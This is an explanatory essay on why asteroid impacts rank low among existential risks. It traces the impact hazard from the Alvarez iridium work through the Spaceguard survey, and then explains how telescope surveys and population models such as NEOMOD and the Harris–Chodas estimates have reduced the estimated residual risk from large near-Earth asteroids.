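# Why asteroids and other natural hazards came to rank low among existential risks

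## Near-Earth objects and the danger as it looked before the surveys

Asteroids and comets orbit the Sun, and now and then one hits the Earth. Small ones burn up in the air. Very large ones can kill off much of the life on the planet, and one probably wiped out the dinosaurs. In the 1980s and 1990s scientists realised that an impact could also wreck modern civilisation, and it became the best-studied way humanity might end. Today, researchers who compare the threats to humanity tend to rank asteroids near the bottom, with volcanoes and other natural hazards, and human-made threats at the top, artificial intelligence above all. Two pieces of evidence lowered asteroids in the ranking. Telescope surveys found most of the large ones near the Earth, and none on course to hit it in the coming century. Our species has also survived for so long that the combined risk of extinction from natural causes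 cannot be very high in any one century.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity worldwide but need not end it. The difference matters for asteroids because most of the early estimates were of global catastrophe. Natural risks, such as impacts and eruptions, come from processes that would exist without human technology, while anthropogenic risks, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI, come from human activity.

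Asteroids are mostly rock or metal. Comets also contain ice, which evaporates near the Sun and gives them a hazy atmosphere or a tail. Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues point out in *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* that an old comet which has lost most of its ice can look just like an asteroid. A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Most of these objects pass through our neighbourhood repeatedly, so astronomers get many chances to spot them. But long-period comets take more than 200 years to go round the Sun, and astronomers usually discover them only as they approach.

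Scientists usually state the risk of an impact as a chance per year, but the numbers are so small that a chance per century is easier to grasp. In *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, the planetary scientist Clark Chapman (2002) puts the chance that an object about 2 km wide will hit the Earth at roughly 1 in a million per year. The chance of avoiding such an impact is then 0.999999 for one year and 0.999999 to the power of 100, or about 0.9999, for a century. That leaves about a 1 in 10,000 chance of an impact during the century. Multiplying the yearly chance by a hundred gives about the same answer, but this shortcut works only while the result is small. Over a million years, it would make an impact certain, when the true chance is about 63% (Chapman rounds it to 50%).

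### From a layer of clay to a workshop in Colorado

A few scientists saw the danger early. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman 1998) lists among the forerunners the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson, who wrote in 1941 about what would happen if an asteroid a few miles wide struck the Earth. Hardly anybody followed this up. Until the mid-1960s, most geologists considered impact craters a subject for people who studied the Moon. Then space probes photographed craters all over Mars and Mercury, and the Apollo astronauts brought back Moon rocks that laboratories could date. Scientists could now measure how often impacts happen by counting the craters on a lunar plain, dividing by the plain's age, and adjusting the result for the Earth, which moves through the same stream of debris.

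A paper about the extinction of the dinosaurs made impacts famous. The physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues had set out to learn how long a centimetre of clay near Gubbio in Italy had taken to form. The clay marks the end of the Cretaceous period, about 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs and about half of all genera then living died out. Iridium, a metal of the platinum group, is scarce in the Earth's crust but much more common in meteorites. If meteoritic dust settles at a steady rate, the amount of iridium in a layer should show how long the layer took to form. *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues, 1980) reported far more iridium than a steady fall of dust would explain. Iridium rose to about 30 times the background level at the Italian sites, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand,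 in each place exactly at the time of the extinction.

The researchers considered more ordinary explanations for the iridium. Clay might collect it, but two older clay layers from the same rocks held no detectable amount. Seawater could have supplied it, but a shallow sea would have held little more than a twentieth of the amount needed. They proposed instead that an asteroid about 10 km wide had hit the Earth and thrown up about 60 times its own mass in pulverised rock. Part of the dust would have stayed in the stratosphere for several years, the darkness would have stopped plants from growing, and the animals that ate them would have starved. The hypothesis lacked a crater until 1991, when geologists recognised one of the right age and size, Chicxulub, under the Yucatán peninsula in Mexico. Some palaeontologists remained unconvinced, but most other scientists in the field accepted the impact.

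In July 1981, NASA held a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, on the danger of further impacts. Its chair was the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, whose research had helped to prove that Meteor Crater in Arizona came from an impact. It is unclear how much the Alvarezes' work influenced the workshop. Chapman, who was there, traces it to a NASA planning retreat in June 1980 and knows of no evidence that the iridium work prompted it. But he and the astronomer David Morrison had earlier described the Alvarezes' hypothesis as part of the motive.

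The lasting result was an estimate of the yearly chance that an impact would destroy civilisation. Chapman and Morrison's *Risk to Civilization* recounts that some of the participants put it at about 1 in 100,000, but stressed that it could conceivably be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million. Per century, the central estimate is 1 in 1,000, and the range is from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 100,000. Asteroids would be among the world's most urgent problems if the highest figure were right, but a government could reasonably leave them to astronomers if the lowest were.

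The spread came from two uncertainties. Astronomers had found only a small fraction of the large near-Earth objects and had to estimate the rest. And no one knew how big an impact civilisation could withstand, which depends on dust and sunlight, harvests and food stores, and how governments respond to food shortages. Telescope surveys later removed most of the doubt about the objects but could do very little to resolve the doubt about harvests and governments, so some of the 1981 uncertainty remains.

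NASA meant to publish the workshop's report but never did. Chapman asked those involved and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and had not finished the report. Some people suspected instead that NASA had buried it, because the workshop took place during the Cold War and the participants had discussed using nuclear explosives against asteroids. Chapman and Morrison published the main conclusions in 1989, in the last chapter of a popular book.

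### The Spaceguard Survey and the choice of one kilometre

The book was well timed. An asteroid passed fairly close to the Earth that year and made headlines, helped by a NASA press release that exaggerated how near it had come. In 1990 a committee of the US House of Representatives directed NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids faster and how to deflect or destroy one. Morrison led the detection study, and its report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison 1992), argued that any programme to prevent impacts had to begin with a comprehensive search. (The name comes from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke.) The group proposed six new telescopes, which would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids wider than 1 km within 25 years.

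The chapter *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* gives the group's reasons for the 1 km figure. An impact by an object below a certain size is a local or regional disaster, and the rest of the world can send help. A larger object would spread fine dust through the stratosphere, dimming the Sun everywhere and ruining harvests around the globe. The group defined a global catastrophe by effects such as the loss of most of the world's food crops for a year, or the death of more than a quarter of the world's population. At a conference in 1991, the most common guess for the size of object that would cause one was about 2 km. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, estimated 1 to 1.5 km for a fast impact, based on the amount of dust that would cool the Earth as much as a "nuclear winter", the cold and darkness that some scientists expect after a large nuclear war. The group settled on a range of 0.5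 to 5 km, with the threshold probably near 2 km and unlikely to be below 1 km.

So 1 km was a cautious choice, at the low end of the sizes that seemed likely to cause a global catastrophe. It was also practical, because large asteroids are brighter and far less numerous. A decade later, Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, estimated that there were 900 to 1,300 wider than 1 km and about 50,000 wider than 300 m. Morrison told Congress it was lucky that the most dangerous asteroids were also the easiest to find.

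Smaller objects arrive much more often than those large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they appeared to pose less risk to any given person. In 1908 an object perhaps 60 m wide exploded over the Tunguska region of Siberia and flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of forest. The group assumed that an impact of this class, by an object up to about 100 m wide, happens somewhere on Earth every 300 years and devastates 5,000 square kilometres. That is about one part in 100,000 of the Earth's surface, so any given person's chance of dying this way is about 1 in 30 million a year. The same calculation for a global catastrophe gives a risk 15 times greater.

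### As likely as dying in a plane crash

The most widely repeated number in the subject also comes from that calculation. The Spaceguard group assumed that a globally catastrophic impact happens once every 500,000 years on average and would kill a quarter of humanity. A person's chance of dying in such an impact is then 1/500,000 × 1/4, or 1 in 2 million a year. Over a life of 75 years, that is about 1 in 27,000. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, added the danger of giant waves from ocean impacts and put the total at about 1 in 20,000. They thought the true figure could lie anywhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000, depending on how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe.

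Chapman and Morrison compared impacts with other causes of death in *Nature* in 1994, and Chapman later presented the comparison to Congress in Chapman (1998), *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*. A US resident's lifetime chance of dying in an impact was 1 in 20,000, the same as in a plane crash. The chance was higher for road accidents (about 1 in 100), homicide (about 1 in 300) and electrocution (1 in 5,000), and lower for floods (1 in 30,000), tornadoes (1 in 60,000) and botulism (about 1 in 3 million).

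The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* prints another version of the list, with 1 in 40,000 for impacts. That figure assumes a catastrophic impact every million years, instead of every 500,000, and a lifetime of a hundred years. Changing only the guess about how often impacts happen moves asteroids from level with plane crashes to below floods.

The comparison surprises people because nobody on record has died in a large impact, while aircraft crash every year. It holds because a large impact would kill so many people. With a world population of 5 billion, an event that kills a quarter of humanity once in 500,000 years kills an average of 2,500 people a year, although the actual toll is zero in practically every year and more than a billion in one. The Spaceguard group itself called this way of counting artificial for such rare events. It is a fair way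 to decide whether asteroids deserve as much public money as floods, but a poor guide to existential risk. It treats a billion deaths at once as equal to a billion spread over thousands of centuries, even though civilisation could easily recover from the spread-out deaths and might never recover if they all came at once.

The 1 in 20,000 figure is also not the chance of extinction. The Spaceguard group wrote that it had in mind a catastrophe that would threaten modern civilisation, not the survival of the species. Morrison and colleagues separately estimated the chance of human extinction, which they thought only a very large comet could still cause, at less than 1 in 100 million a year. That makes extinction at least two hundred times less likely than the global catastrophe. Even before the surveys, then, the people who worked hardest to draw attention to asteroids did not think one was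 likely to wipe out humanity. An impact that wrecked civilisation but left survivors would count as an existential catastrophe only if they never recovered, and whether they would recover depends on people and cannot be inferred from crater counts.

### The comet that hit Jupiter, and NASA's goal

The Spaceguard report had little effect at first. NASA provided about half a million dollars for searches in 1993 but showed no interest in building the telescopes. Veterans of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, some with very ambitious ideas, had joined the companion study of how to deflect asteroids, and journalists wondered whether the weapons laboratories were looking for a new enemy. Chapman also recalls a "giggle factor" that made it hard for officials to take up the subject without inviting jokes.

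In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter over the course of a week. They left dark marks as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through backyard telescopes. Jupiter gets hit at least a thousand times more often than the Earth does, so the event hardly changed the odds for us, but it did push politicians to act. Before the last fragment had struck, the House science committee told NASA to catalogue, as far as practicable, all comets and asteroids wider than 1 km on Earth-crossing orbits within ten years.

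Shoemaker led the group that drew up the plan. Electronic detectors had by then improved enough that fewer and smaller telescopes would do. The group estimated that there were about 2,000 near-Earth objects wider than 1 km and that astronomers had found 7% of them. It expected the plan to raise that share to between 60 and 70% within a decade and above 90% five years after that, at a cost of $24 million over the first five years. NASA passed the plan to Congress in August 1995 but recommended not starting it because money was tight.

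NASA gradually came to support the search. Its strategic plan soon included the aim of finding 90% of potentially hazardous asteroids wider than 1 km within ten years, though with little new money. In March 1998 an astronomer announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and newspapers around the world ran alarming headlines for a day before other astronomers showed that it could not. Congress called a hearing for May. The NASA official Carl Pilcher testified there that the agency was committed to the 90% goal and had doubled its search budget to $3 million a year, according to a NASA memo, *Asteroids* (1998). People now call the 90% target the Spaceguard goal. Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, describe it as a directive from Congress. The idea did come from Congress, though not quite the wording.

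At the same hearing, Chapman told the committee that astronomers knew about 245 of the estimated 2,000 large asteroids. None of the known ones would hit the Earth in the foreseeable future, but any of the others could hit that afternoon. At the rate of discovery then, finding 90% of the large asteroids would take nearly a century.

All the estimates from these years were long-run averages. Lunar craters show how often large objects arrive over millions of years, but not whether one will arrive in the next hundred. Astronomers can predict that for the asteroids they have catalogued, because they can calculate where each one will be for decades ahead. A catalogue doesn't cover comets that nobody has seen yet, eruptions, or natural dangers that nobody has thought of. For those, the best evidence is the fossil record, which shows how long species tend to last before natural causes kill them off.

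## How surveys find large asteroids and estimate how many are missing

An asteroid looks like a faint star in a telescope image, but it moves against the stars. Survey telescopes therefore photograph the same patch of sky several times in one night, and software searches the images for points of light that have shifted. The Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, one of the two most productive searches, usually takes four exposures of about 30 seconds each. An object counts as detected if the software picks it up in at least three of the images and links the points correctly (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024, *NEOMOD 2*). Camera flaws and noise constantly produce stray points, but three of them rarely line up by chance.

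One night of observations shows which way the asteroid is moving across the sky and how fast, but not how far away it is, because a slow asteroid nearby can leave the same track as a fast one farther away. Other telescopes follow the asteroid over the next days and weeks and send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, the world's clearing house for asteroid observations. Each new position rules out some of the orbits that fitted the earlier ones. After several years, the orbit is usually precise enough to predict where the asteroid will be for the next century.

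In 2023 the catalogue held more than 32,000 near-Earth asteroids, and astronomers had followed almost half of them for less than a week before losing them. Most of the lost asteroids are small and visible only while they pass close to the Earth. Large asteroids stay visible from much farther away, which gives astronomers time to determine their orbits.

To check for impacts, a computer calculates the asteroid's path in small steps, usually for about a hundred years ahead, updating the pull of the Sun and planets at each step. The measurements are never perfect, so it repeats the calculation for many slightly different orbits that all fit them. If 3 out of 30,000 such orbits hit the Earth on a certain day in 2090, the chance of that impact is about 1 in 10,000. New observations shrink the range of possible orbits. This can raise the chance for a while, because the Earth takes up a larger share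 of a smaller range, but usually the Earth then falls outside the range and the chance drops to zero. In January 2026, 1,894 of about 40,500 known asteroids were on the European Space Agency's list of objects that might still hit the Earth, according to ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026). The calculation gets less reliable the further ahead it goes, mainly because a close pass by a planet magnifies small errors in the orbit.

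### Brightness and size

Most surveys measure how bright an asteroid is, and astronomers have to work out its size from that. Once they know the orbit, they can calculate the absolute magnitude, H, which is how bright the asteroid would look at a standard distance from both the Sun and the observer. The scale runs backwards, so a lower H means a brighter object, and a difference of 5 means a hundredfold difference in brightness. The diameter is then

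D = 1,329 km × 10^(−H/5) ÷ √p

where p is the asteroid's albedo, roughly the share of sunlight that it reflects. Astronomers traditionally assume an albedo of 0.14. An asteroid with an H of 17.75 then comes out almost exactly 1 km wide, so "wider than 1 km" in a survey report often just means "brighter than 17.75".

*NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) describes the near-Earth population as a mixture of dark asteroids, with albedos clustered around 0.03, and bright ones, with albedos clustered around 0.17. Two asteroids with an H of 17.75 look the same in an ordinary telescope, but the formula gives a width of 0.9 km if the albedo is 0.17 and 2.2 km if it is 0.03. If they are equally dense, the dark one has about 13 times the mass and, at the same speed, hits with about 13 times the energy.

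An infrared telescope avoids most of this problem because it detects an asteroid's heat, which depends mainly on its size and much less on how well it reflects light. NASA's WISE space telescope scanned the whole sky in infrared in 2010 and early 2011. Before its coolant ran out, its asteroid search, called NEOWISE, detected 428 near-Earth objects, 114 of them new. From this sample, the NEOWISE team estimated that there were 981 near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km. Astronomers had already found 911 of these, or 93%, as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported in *NASA Space Telescope Finds Fewer Asteroids Near Earth* (2011). None of the 911 threatened the Earth in the next few centuries. NASA announced that it had met the Spaceguard goal of finding 90%.

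### Counting asteroids that nobody has seen

The 93% figure depends on an estimate of the total number of asteroids, including those no telescope has detected. One way to estimate that total is to measure how often a survey finds asteroids that astronomers already know about.

Suppose a catalogue holds 90 large asteroids. A telescope then surveys the sky independently and detects 50 large asteroids, 45 of which are already in the catalogue. If the 50 are a fair sample, the catalogue contains 90% of all large asteroids, so the total is 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 and ten are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking what fraction of the next catch is marked.

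Luck matters when the numbers are this small. If the telescope had detected 43 known asteroids, the same calculation would have given 15 missing, and if it had detected 47, the result would have been 6. A biased sample is a worse problem, because observing for longer doesn't fix it. Suppose another 20 asteroids have orbits that keep them out of sight. They are not in the catalogue and the telescope doesn't detect them, so the calculation still gives a total of 100. The true total is 120, and the catalogue is only 75% complete.

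Alan Harris, an American planetary scientist, and Paul Chodas of JPL have done the most to refine this method. They simulate surveys of an artificial population of asteroids to correct for some orbits being easier to observe than others. In *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated* (2021), they estimated there are 940 ± 10 near-Earth asteroids brighter than 17.75. They analysed four surveys separately and found no significant differences, and switching to a new model of the orbits changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one telescope's equipment or schedule, but weaker evidence against blind spots that all four surveys share, since they all observed from the ground, at night, and in those years from the northern hemisphere.

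NEOMOD 2 is a computer model that uses the other approach, working out what a survey could not have seen and correcting for it. Nesvorný and colleagues used nearly ten years of images from Catalina's telescope on Mount Lemmon. They knew which catalogued asteroids should appear in each set of images, so they could check which ones the software had detected. It detected around 95% of the bright ones, but the share fell steeply for those almost too faint for the telescope to see. The researchers then simulated 10,000 asteroids in each class of orbit and used the record of where the telescope had pointed to calculate the chance that the survey would have detected each one at least once.

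For example, if an asteroid came into view ten times and the survey had a 10% chance of catching it each time, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. The survey would find about 65% of such asteroids, so if it found 13, there would probably be about 20 in total.

This breaks down for orbits where the chance of detection is close to zero, because finding no asteroids there doesn't show how many exist. Nesvorný and colleagues estimated the numbers on those orbits by simulating how asteroids reach them. Near-Earth asteroids mostly come from the main asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter, where the planets' gravity gradually moves some of them onto new orbits. The team simulated 100,000 bodies leaving each of eleven regions of the belt, along with comets, and recorded the orbits they drifted into. They then found the mixture of sources that best matched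 Catalina's detections and used it to predict how many asteroids should be on the orbits that Catalina covers poorly. Their total was 936 ± 29, almost the same as Harris and Chodas's.

### Why the number missing keeps changing

The estimated total has halved since Shoemaker's group put it at about 2,000 in 1995. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) gave about 1,100, NEOWISE later gave 981, and NASA's *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (2017) gave about 934. These lower estimates greatly raised the completeness figures. The 911 asteroids that NASA counted in 2011 would have been only 46% of 2,000, and finding 90% of 2,000 would have meant finding 1,800, nearly twice as many as seem to exist.

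In 2017 Harris noticed a mistake in his earlier estimates. The Minor Planet Center rounded absolute magnitudes to the nearest tenth, while Harris had grouped asteroids using boundaries at whole and half magnitudes. An asteroid of magnitude 18.04 was rounded to 18.0 and counted in the brighter group. In effect, every boundary was 0.05 magnitudes too faint, so each count included some asteroids that were too faint to belong there. Correcting the error reduced his estimate by only about 7%, from 990 to 921. But astronomers had already found 884, so the number still missing fell from 106 to 37. Harris and Chodas later moved the boundaries to 17.25, 17.75 and so on. These lie halfway between two tenths, so rounding can't move an asteroid into a different group.

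The number of asteroids still missing is the estimated total minus the number found. Both numbers are large and the difference between them is small, so a modest error in either can change the result a lot. Even the number found has changed. According to Nesvorný and colleagues, the catalogue listed 898 near-Earth asteroids brighter than magnitude 17.75 in August 2020, 854 in October 2022 and 805 in March 2023. The count fell because revised magnitudes were slightly fainter on average, and nearly a hundred asteroids no longer met the cutoff.

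This explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two methods. Harris and Chodas estimated a total of 940, compared with 898 in the 2020 catalogue, so about 42 were missing and the catalogue was about 96% complete. NEOMOD 2 estimates a total of 936, compared with 854 in the 2022 catalogue, so about 82 were missing (range 44 to 123) and the catalogue was 91% complete, give or take 4 points. The totals match closely partly by coincidence, because the two teams used different magnitudes for the same asteroids. Adjusted to the 2023 catalogue, NEOMOD 2's total would be about 882, and the catalogue would still be 91% complete. Harris and Chodas redid their estimate with that catalogue and again got about 96%. Nesvorný and colleagues concede that counting repeat detections may be the more accurate method for asteroids this bright, because there are so many repeats to count.

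If NEOMOD 2 is right, though, NASA probably announced too early that the Spaceguard goal had been met. Astronomers found roughly 80 of those 854 asteroids after 2011, so they knew of about 775 at the time of the announcement, or 83% of the model's total. The surveys would have passed 90% only towards the end of the decade. The comparison is rough, because NEOWISE counted asteroids by size and NEOMOD 2 counts them by brightness.

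Counting by size gives a lower total. NEOMOD 3 combines the brightness counts from Catalina with the albedos from NEOWISE and gives 830 ± 60 near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km. The error is larger because the albedos come from only 428 objects, and a simple version of the model gives 780 while a more detailed one gives 873. Harris and Chodas warn that small uncertainties in the albedos make any count by size much less certain than a count by brightness.

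Dark asteroids are also harder to find. One that is 1 km wide, with an albedo of 0.03, has an H of about 19.4, and NEOMOD 2's figures imply that surveys had found only about 70% of asteroids around that brightness by October 2022. About a third of asteroids between 1 and 3 km wide are dark, so the share found is probably a little lower when asteroids are counted by size rather than by brightness. The difference can't be very large, because the larger dark asteroids are still bright enough to find easily. When Harris tried several plausible mixtures of dark and bright asteroids in 2017, his estimate of the total ranged from about 750 to 900, but the share found stayed close to 96%.

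NASA's figures fall between the two methods. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 asteroids wider than 1 km and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, which makes the catalogue about 95% complete. The 874 already exceeds NEOMOD 3's best estimate of how many exist, which is possible because most asteroids' sizes are still guessed from their brightness. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (Hadjara, Pomazan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 42,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes were known by October 2026, about 900 of them wider than 1 km. These counts leave out long-period comets.

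Surveys have found a much larger share of the very largest asteroids than of smaller ones. Astronomers know of about 50 near-Earth objects with an H below 15, meaning wider than about 3.5 km, and think that list is nearly complete. Among objects 140 m or larger, which could devastate a region, NASA counted 11,373 found and estimated that about 14,000 remained undiscovered.

### Where a large asteroid can still hide

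Surveys found the large asteroids on convenient orbits first, so those still missing tend to be on orbits that make them harder to find. Nesvorný and colleagues list seven near-Earth asteroids brighter than absolute magnitude 17.75 that were discovered in 2022 and 2023, which give an idea of what is left. Five have orbits tilted by more than 30 degrees to the plane of the Earth's orbit, which takes them far from the part of the sky where most asteroids are. Five have an average distance from the Sun more than 2.8 times the Earth's, so they spend most of their time far away and faint. The team estimates that at this rate it could take more than a decade to find 99% of the large asteroids.

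Surveys can miss asteroids that are bright enough to detect if the telescopes never point at them. The team simulated a large number of bright asteroids and checked them against the actual observing record of two Catalina telescopes from 2005 to 2022. About 4% did not appear in any image. The same share of the whole population would be nearly 40 asteroids, though other surveys will have found some of them.

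Most of these have orbits not much larger than the Earth's. An asteroid that takes 1.05 years to orbit the Sun falls behind the Earth by only about a twentieth of a lap each year, so if it starts on the far side of the Sun, it takes about ten years to come round to our side. Asteroids with orbital periods close to two or three years can also stay hidden for a long time, because the same arrangement of Earth, Sun and asteroid keeps repeating. Others are well placed only when they are in the southern sky, which Catalina's Arizona telescopes cover poorly. Two new telescopes in the ATLAS survey network, in Chile and South Africa, are filling that gap. The one in Chile has already found 2022 RX3, a potentially hazardous asteroid with an H of 17.7.

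The region around the Sun is the hardest to search. A telescope on the ground can look there only briefly after sunset or before dawn, close to the horizon, through a thick layer of air and against a bright sky. Astronomers found 2022 AP7 in January 2022 by using a wide-angle camera on a 4-metre telescope in Chile to search the twilight sky for asteroids inside the Earth's orbit. It is about 1.5 km wide, and its orbit crosses the Earth's and extends almost to Jupiter's. It goes round the Sun in almost exactly five years, so each time it returns to the inner solar system, the Earth is in nearly the same place, currently on the other side of the Sun. Surveys therefore missed it for more than twenty years, although it is well above the Spaceguard size. It poses no danger in the coming century.

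An asteroid that always stays inside the Earth's orbit is even harder to find, but it can't hit us unless its orbit changes. Asteroids like 2022 AP7 matter more here because they cross the Earth's path, and the Sun's glare usually hides them when they are close enough to see. Much smaller objects can also arrive from the Sun's direction without warning, as one about 20 m wide did in 2013 before exploding near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injuring more than 1,500 people.

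Two new telescopes should find many of the missing asteroids. One, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, has an 8.4-metre mirror and photographs the whole southern sky every few nights. Its first test images, released in June 2025, contained 2,104 new asteroids, seven of them near-Earth objects. It has since begun its main ten-year survey, according to Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*. Rubin should eventually find tens of thousands of new near-Earth asteroids, according to a forecast in GPS Daily's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered!*. Nearly all of them will be small, because few large ones are left to find.

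NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA is building to look for near-Earth objects, is better suited to finding dark asteroids and those near the Sun. It will observe from a position about 1.5 million km sunward of Earth and will search to within 45 degrees of the Sun without waiting for twilight. As of February 2026, NASA still planned to launch it in 2027 (thetimes.gr, 2026). Its main task is to find asteroids in the 140 m class, and its designers expect it to raise the catalogued share of these to about three-quarters after five years of operation. It will also detect many known asteroids, and its infrared measurements will show how many of those thought to be a kilometre wide really are.

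## How a catalogue lowers the estimated risk of impact

Astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, but nobody has moved any of them. In an online discussion, *Near earth asteroids are the primary threat set here*, one commenter compares the surveys to looking up, seeing that the ceiling isn't about to collapse, and announcing that falling objects are a solved problem. On this view, the surveys gave no reason to raise the estimated risk, but they didn't lower it either. Another commenter replies that if today's asteroids won't hit us soon, our risk in the near future must be below the long-term average.

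A catalogue of asteroids can lower the estimated risk of impact without changing how often asteroids hit on average. Inspecting a ceiling has a similar effect. Suppose one old ceiling in a thousand collapses each year. If a builder inspects one and finds it sound, the chance that it will fall this year is much lower, even though the inspection hasn't strengthened it and old ceilings in general still collapse as often as before. Similarly, according to *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004), once astronomers have shown that the known asteroids can't hit within a century, only the undiscovered ones pose a threat during that time.

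### The long-run average and what remains of it

The long-run average risk is the chance of an impact in a typical century, ignoring what astronomers know about individual objects. The residual risk is the part from objects they haven't found. To calculate the residual risk from the long-run average, we need to know how much risk a single asteroid contributes.

For its 2017 report, NASA's team took 100,000 simulated orbits, calculated how often an asteroid on each would hit the Earth, and averaged the results. They found that the average near-Earth asteroid would hit about once in 600 million years. The team could check this figure against fireballs. About 600 million near-Earth objects are at least 3 m wide, so about one of them should hit the atmosphere each year, which is fairly close to the observed rate.

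If each asteroid wider than 1 km has a 1 in 600 million chance of hitting Earth per year, its chance per century is 1 in 6 million. With about 1,000 such asteroids, the long-run average risk of an impact is 1 in 6,000 per century. If astronomers find 950 of them and show that none will hit in the next hundred years, the risk from the remaining 50 is 50 in 6 million, or 1 in 120,000.

The survey could also have raised the estimate. Before it began, there was a chance of about 1 in 6,300 that one of those 950 asteroids was on course to hit within the century, and finding it would have taken the estimate from 1 in 6,000 to near certainty. The average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the 1 in 6,000 that astronomers started with. The search was very likely to lower the estimate a lot and had a small chance of raising it enormously, so nobody could have known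 in advance that it would fall. If the survey had found an asteroid on course to hit, the warning would have given people time to try to deflect it.

### Ord's odds

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century and 1 in 120,000 in the next one. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, cites Ord for both figures but gives the first as 1 in 5,000, which matches the older estimate of one impact every 500,000 years. Ord's 1 in 6,000 fits the second figure better, because 5% of it is exactly 1 in 120,000, while 5% of 1 in 5,000 is 1 in 100,000.

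The remaining risk of impact depends heavily on how many asteroids are still missing. At NASA's impact rate per asteroid, the risk is about 1 in 140,000 per century if 42 are missing, as Harris and Chodas estimate, and about 1 in 73,000 if 82 are missing, as in NEOMOD 2. Newberry was too optimistic in suggesting that, if the best models are right, the surveys have tracked every asteroid wider than 1 km. Both models have dozens missing, and astronomers found the 1.5 km asteroid 2022 AP7 the year after Newberry wrote.

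These figures are also calculated as if each missing asteroid were average, which is probably wrong. Many of the missing ones have steeply tilted orbits, which makes a collision less likely. Others have orbits much like the Earth's, so they approach slowly and the Earth's gravity has more time to pull them in, which makes a collision more likely. Nobody knows exactly how these effects balance, so 1 in 120,000 is best read as around 1 in 100,000.

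For asteroids wider than 10 km, Ord puts the odds of an impact at 1 in 1.5 million in an average century and about 1 in 150 million in the next. NASA's 2017 population table implies that there are about four near-Earth asteroids this large. If each has a 1 in 6 million chance of hitting Earth in a century, the total is 1 in 1.5 million. The second figure follows if 1% are still undiscovered, the share that NASA's team assumed for asteroids 8 to 10 km wide. With only four asteroids, 1% undiscovered means about a 4% chance that one more exists.

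That 4% is hard to verify. The team warned that its usual method, counting how often surveys rediscover known asteroids, gives no meaningful estimate for the largest ones, because every detection is now a repeat. But even if one asteroid wider than 10 km were definitely still missing, its chance of hitting us in the next century would be only about 1 in 6 million.

All of these are odds of an impact. The odds of extinction also depend on what the impact does to the climate and on how people cope.

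The residual risk should keep falling. NASA's team found that surveys were discovering large asteroids at about a third of the rate ten years earlier, after adjusting for better telescopes. The team estimated that reducing the number of undiscovered asteroids from 56 to one would take about 40 years at the 2017 level of searching.

### Recounting and clearing

The estimated risk has also fallen because astronomers now think there are fewer large asteroids than they once did. At NASA's rate per asteroid, the 2,000 estimated in 1995 would mean an impact chance of 1 in 3,000 per century. With about 940 asteroids, it is roughly 1 in 6,400. This correction halved the estimate of the long-run average risk. Ruling out an impact by 95% of the asteroids then cut the estimated risk for the coming century by a further factor of twenty.

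Cataloguing has so far done much less to lower the estimated risk from smaller asteroids. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) estimated how often an object wider than about 140 m hits the Earth. They generated 5 million imaginary asteroids from the NEOMOD 2 model and used JPL's orbit software to follow each one for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which is a rate of 3 ÷ (5 million × 150), or 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. Multiplying that by an estimated 22,800 real asteroids of this size gives one impact about every 11,000 years.

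Harris and Chodas, and separately Nesvorný and colleagues, had estimated about one impact every 25,000 years. The difference between their estimates and the students' result may well be due to chance, since the students' simulation would produce three or more hits about 15% of the time even if 25,000 years is right.

Nugent and colleagues point out that discoveries have already "retired" some of this risk, because none of the known asteroids has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. Estimates of the share found range from 38 to 55%, so the chance of an impact falls from about 0.9% in an average century to between 0.4 and 0.6% in the next one, a cut of around half. For kilometre-sized asteroids, the cut is about 95%.

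They also collected earlier estimates of the impact rate, going back to 1941, and found them broadly similar despite the huge growth in the number of known asteroids. Estimates of the long-run average should stay stable, since finding an asteroid doesn't change how often asteroids hit. They take the agreement as a sign that the undiscovered asteroids are much like the known ones, but it is only weak support for this because the highest estimate is 50 times the lowest.

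### From the chance of an impact to expected deaths

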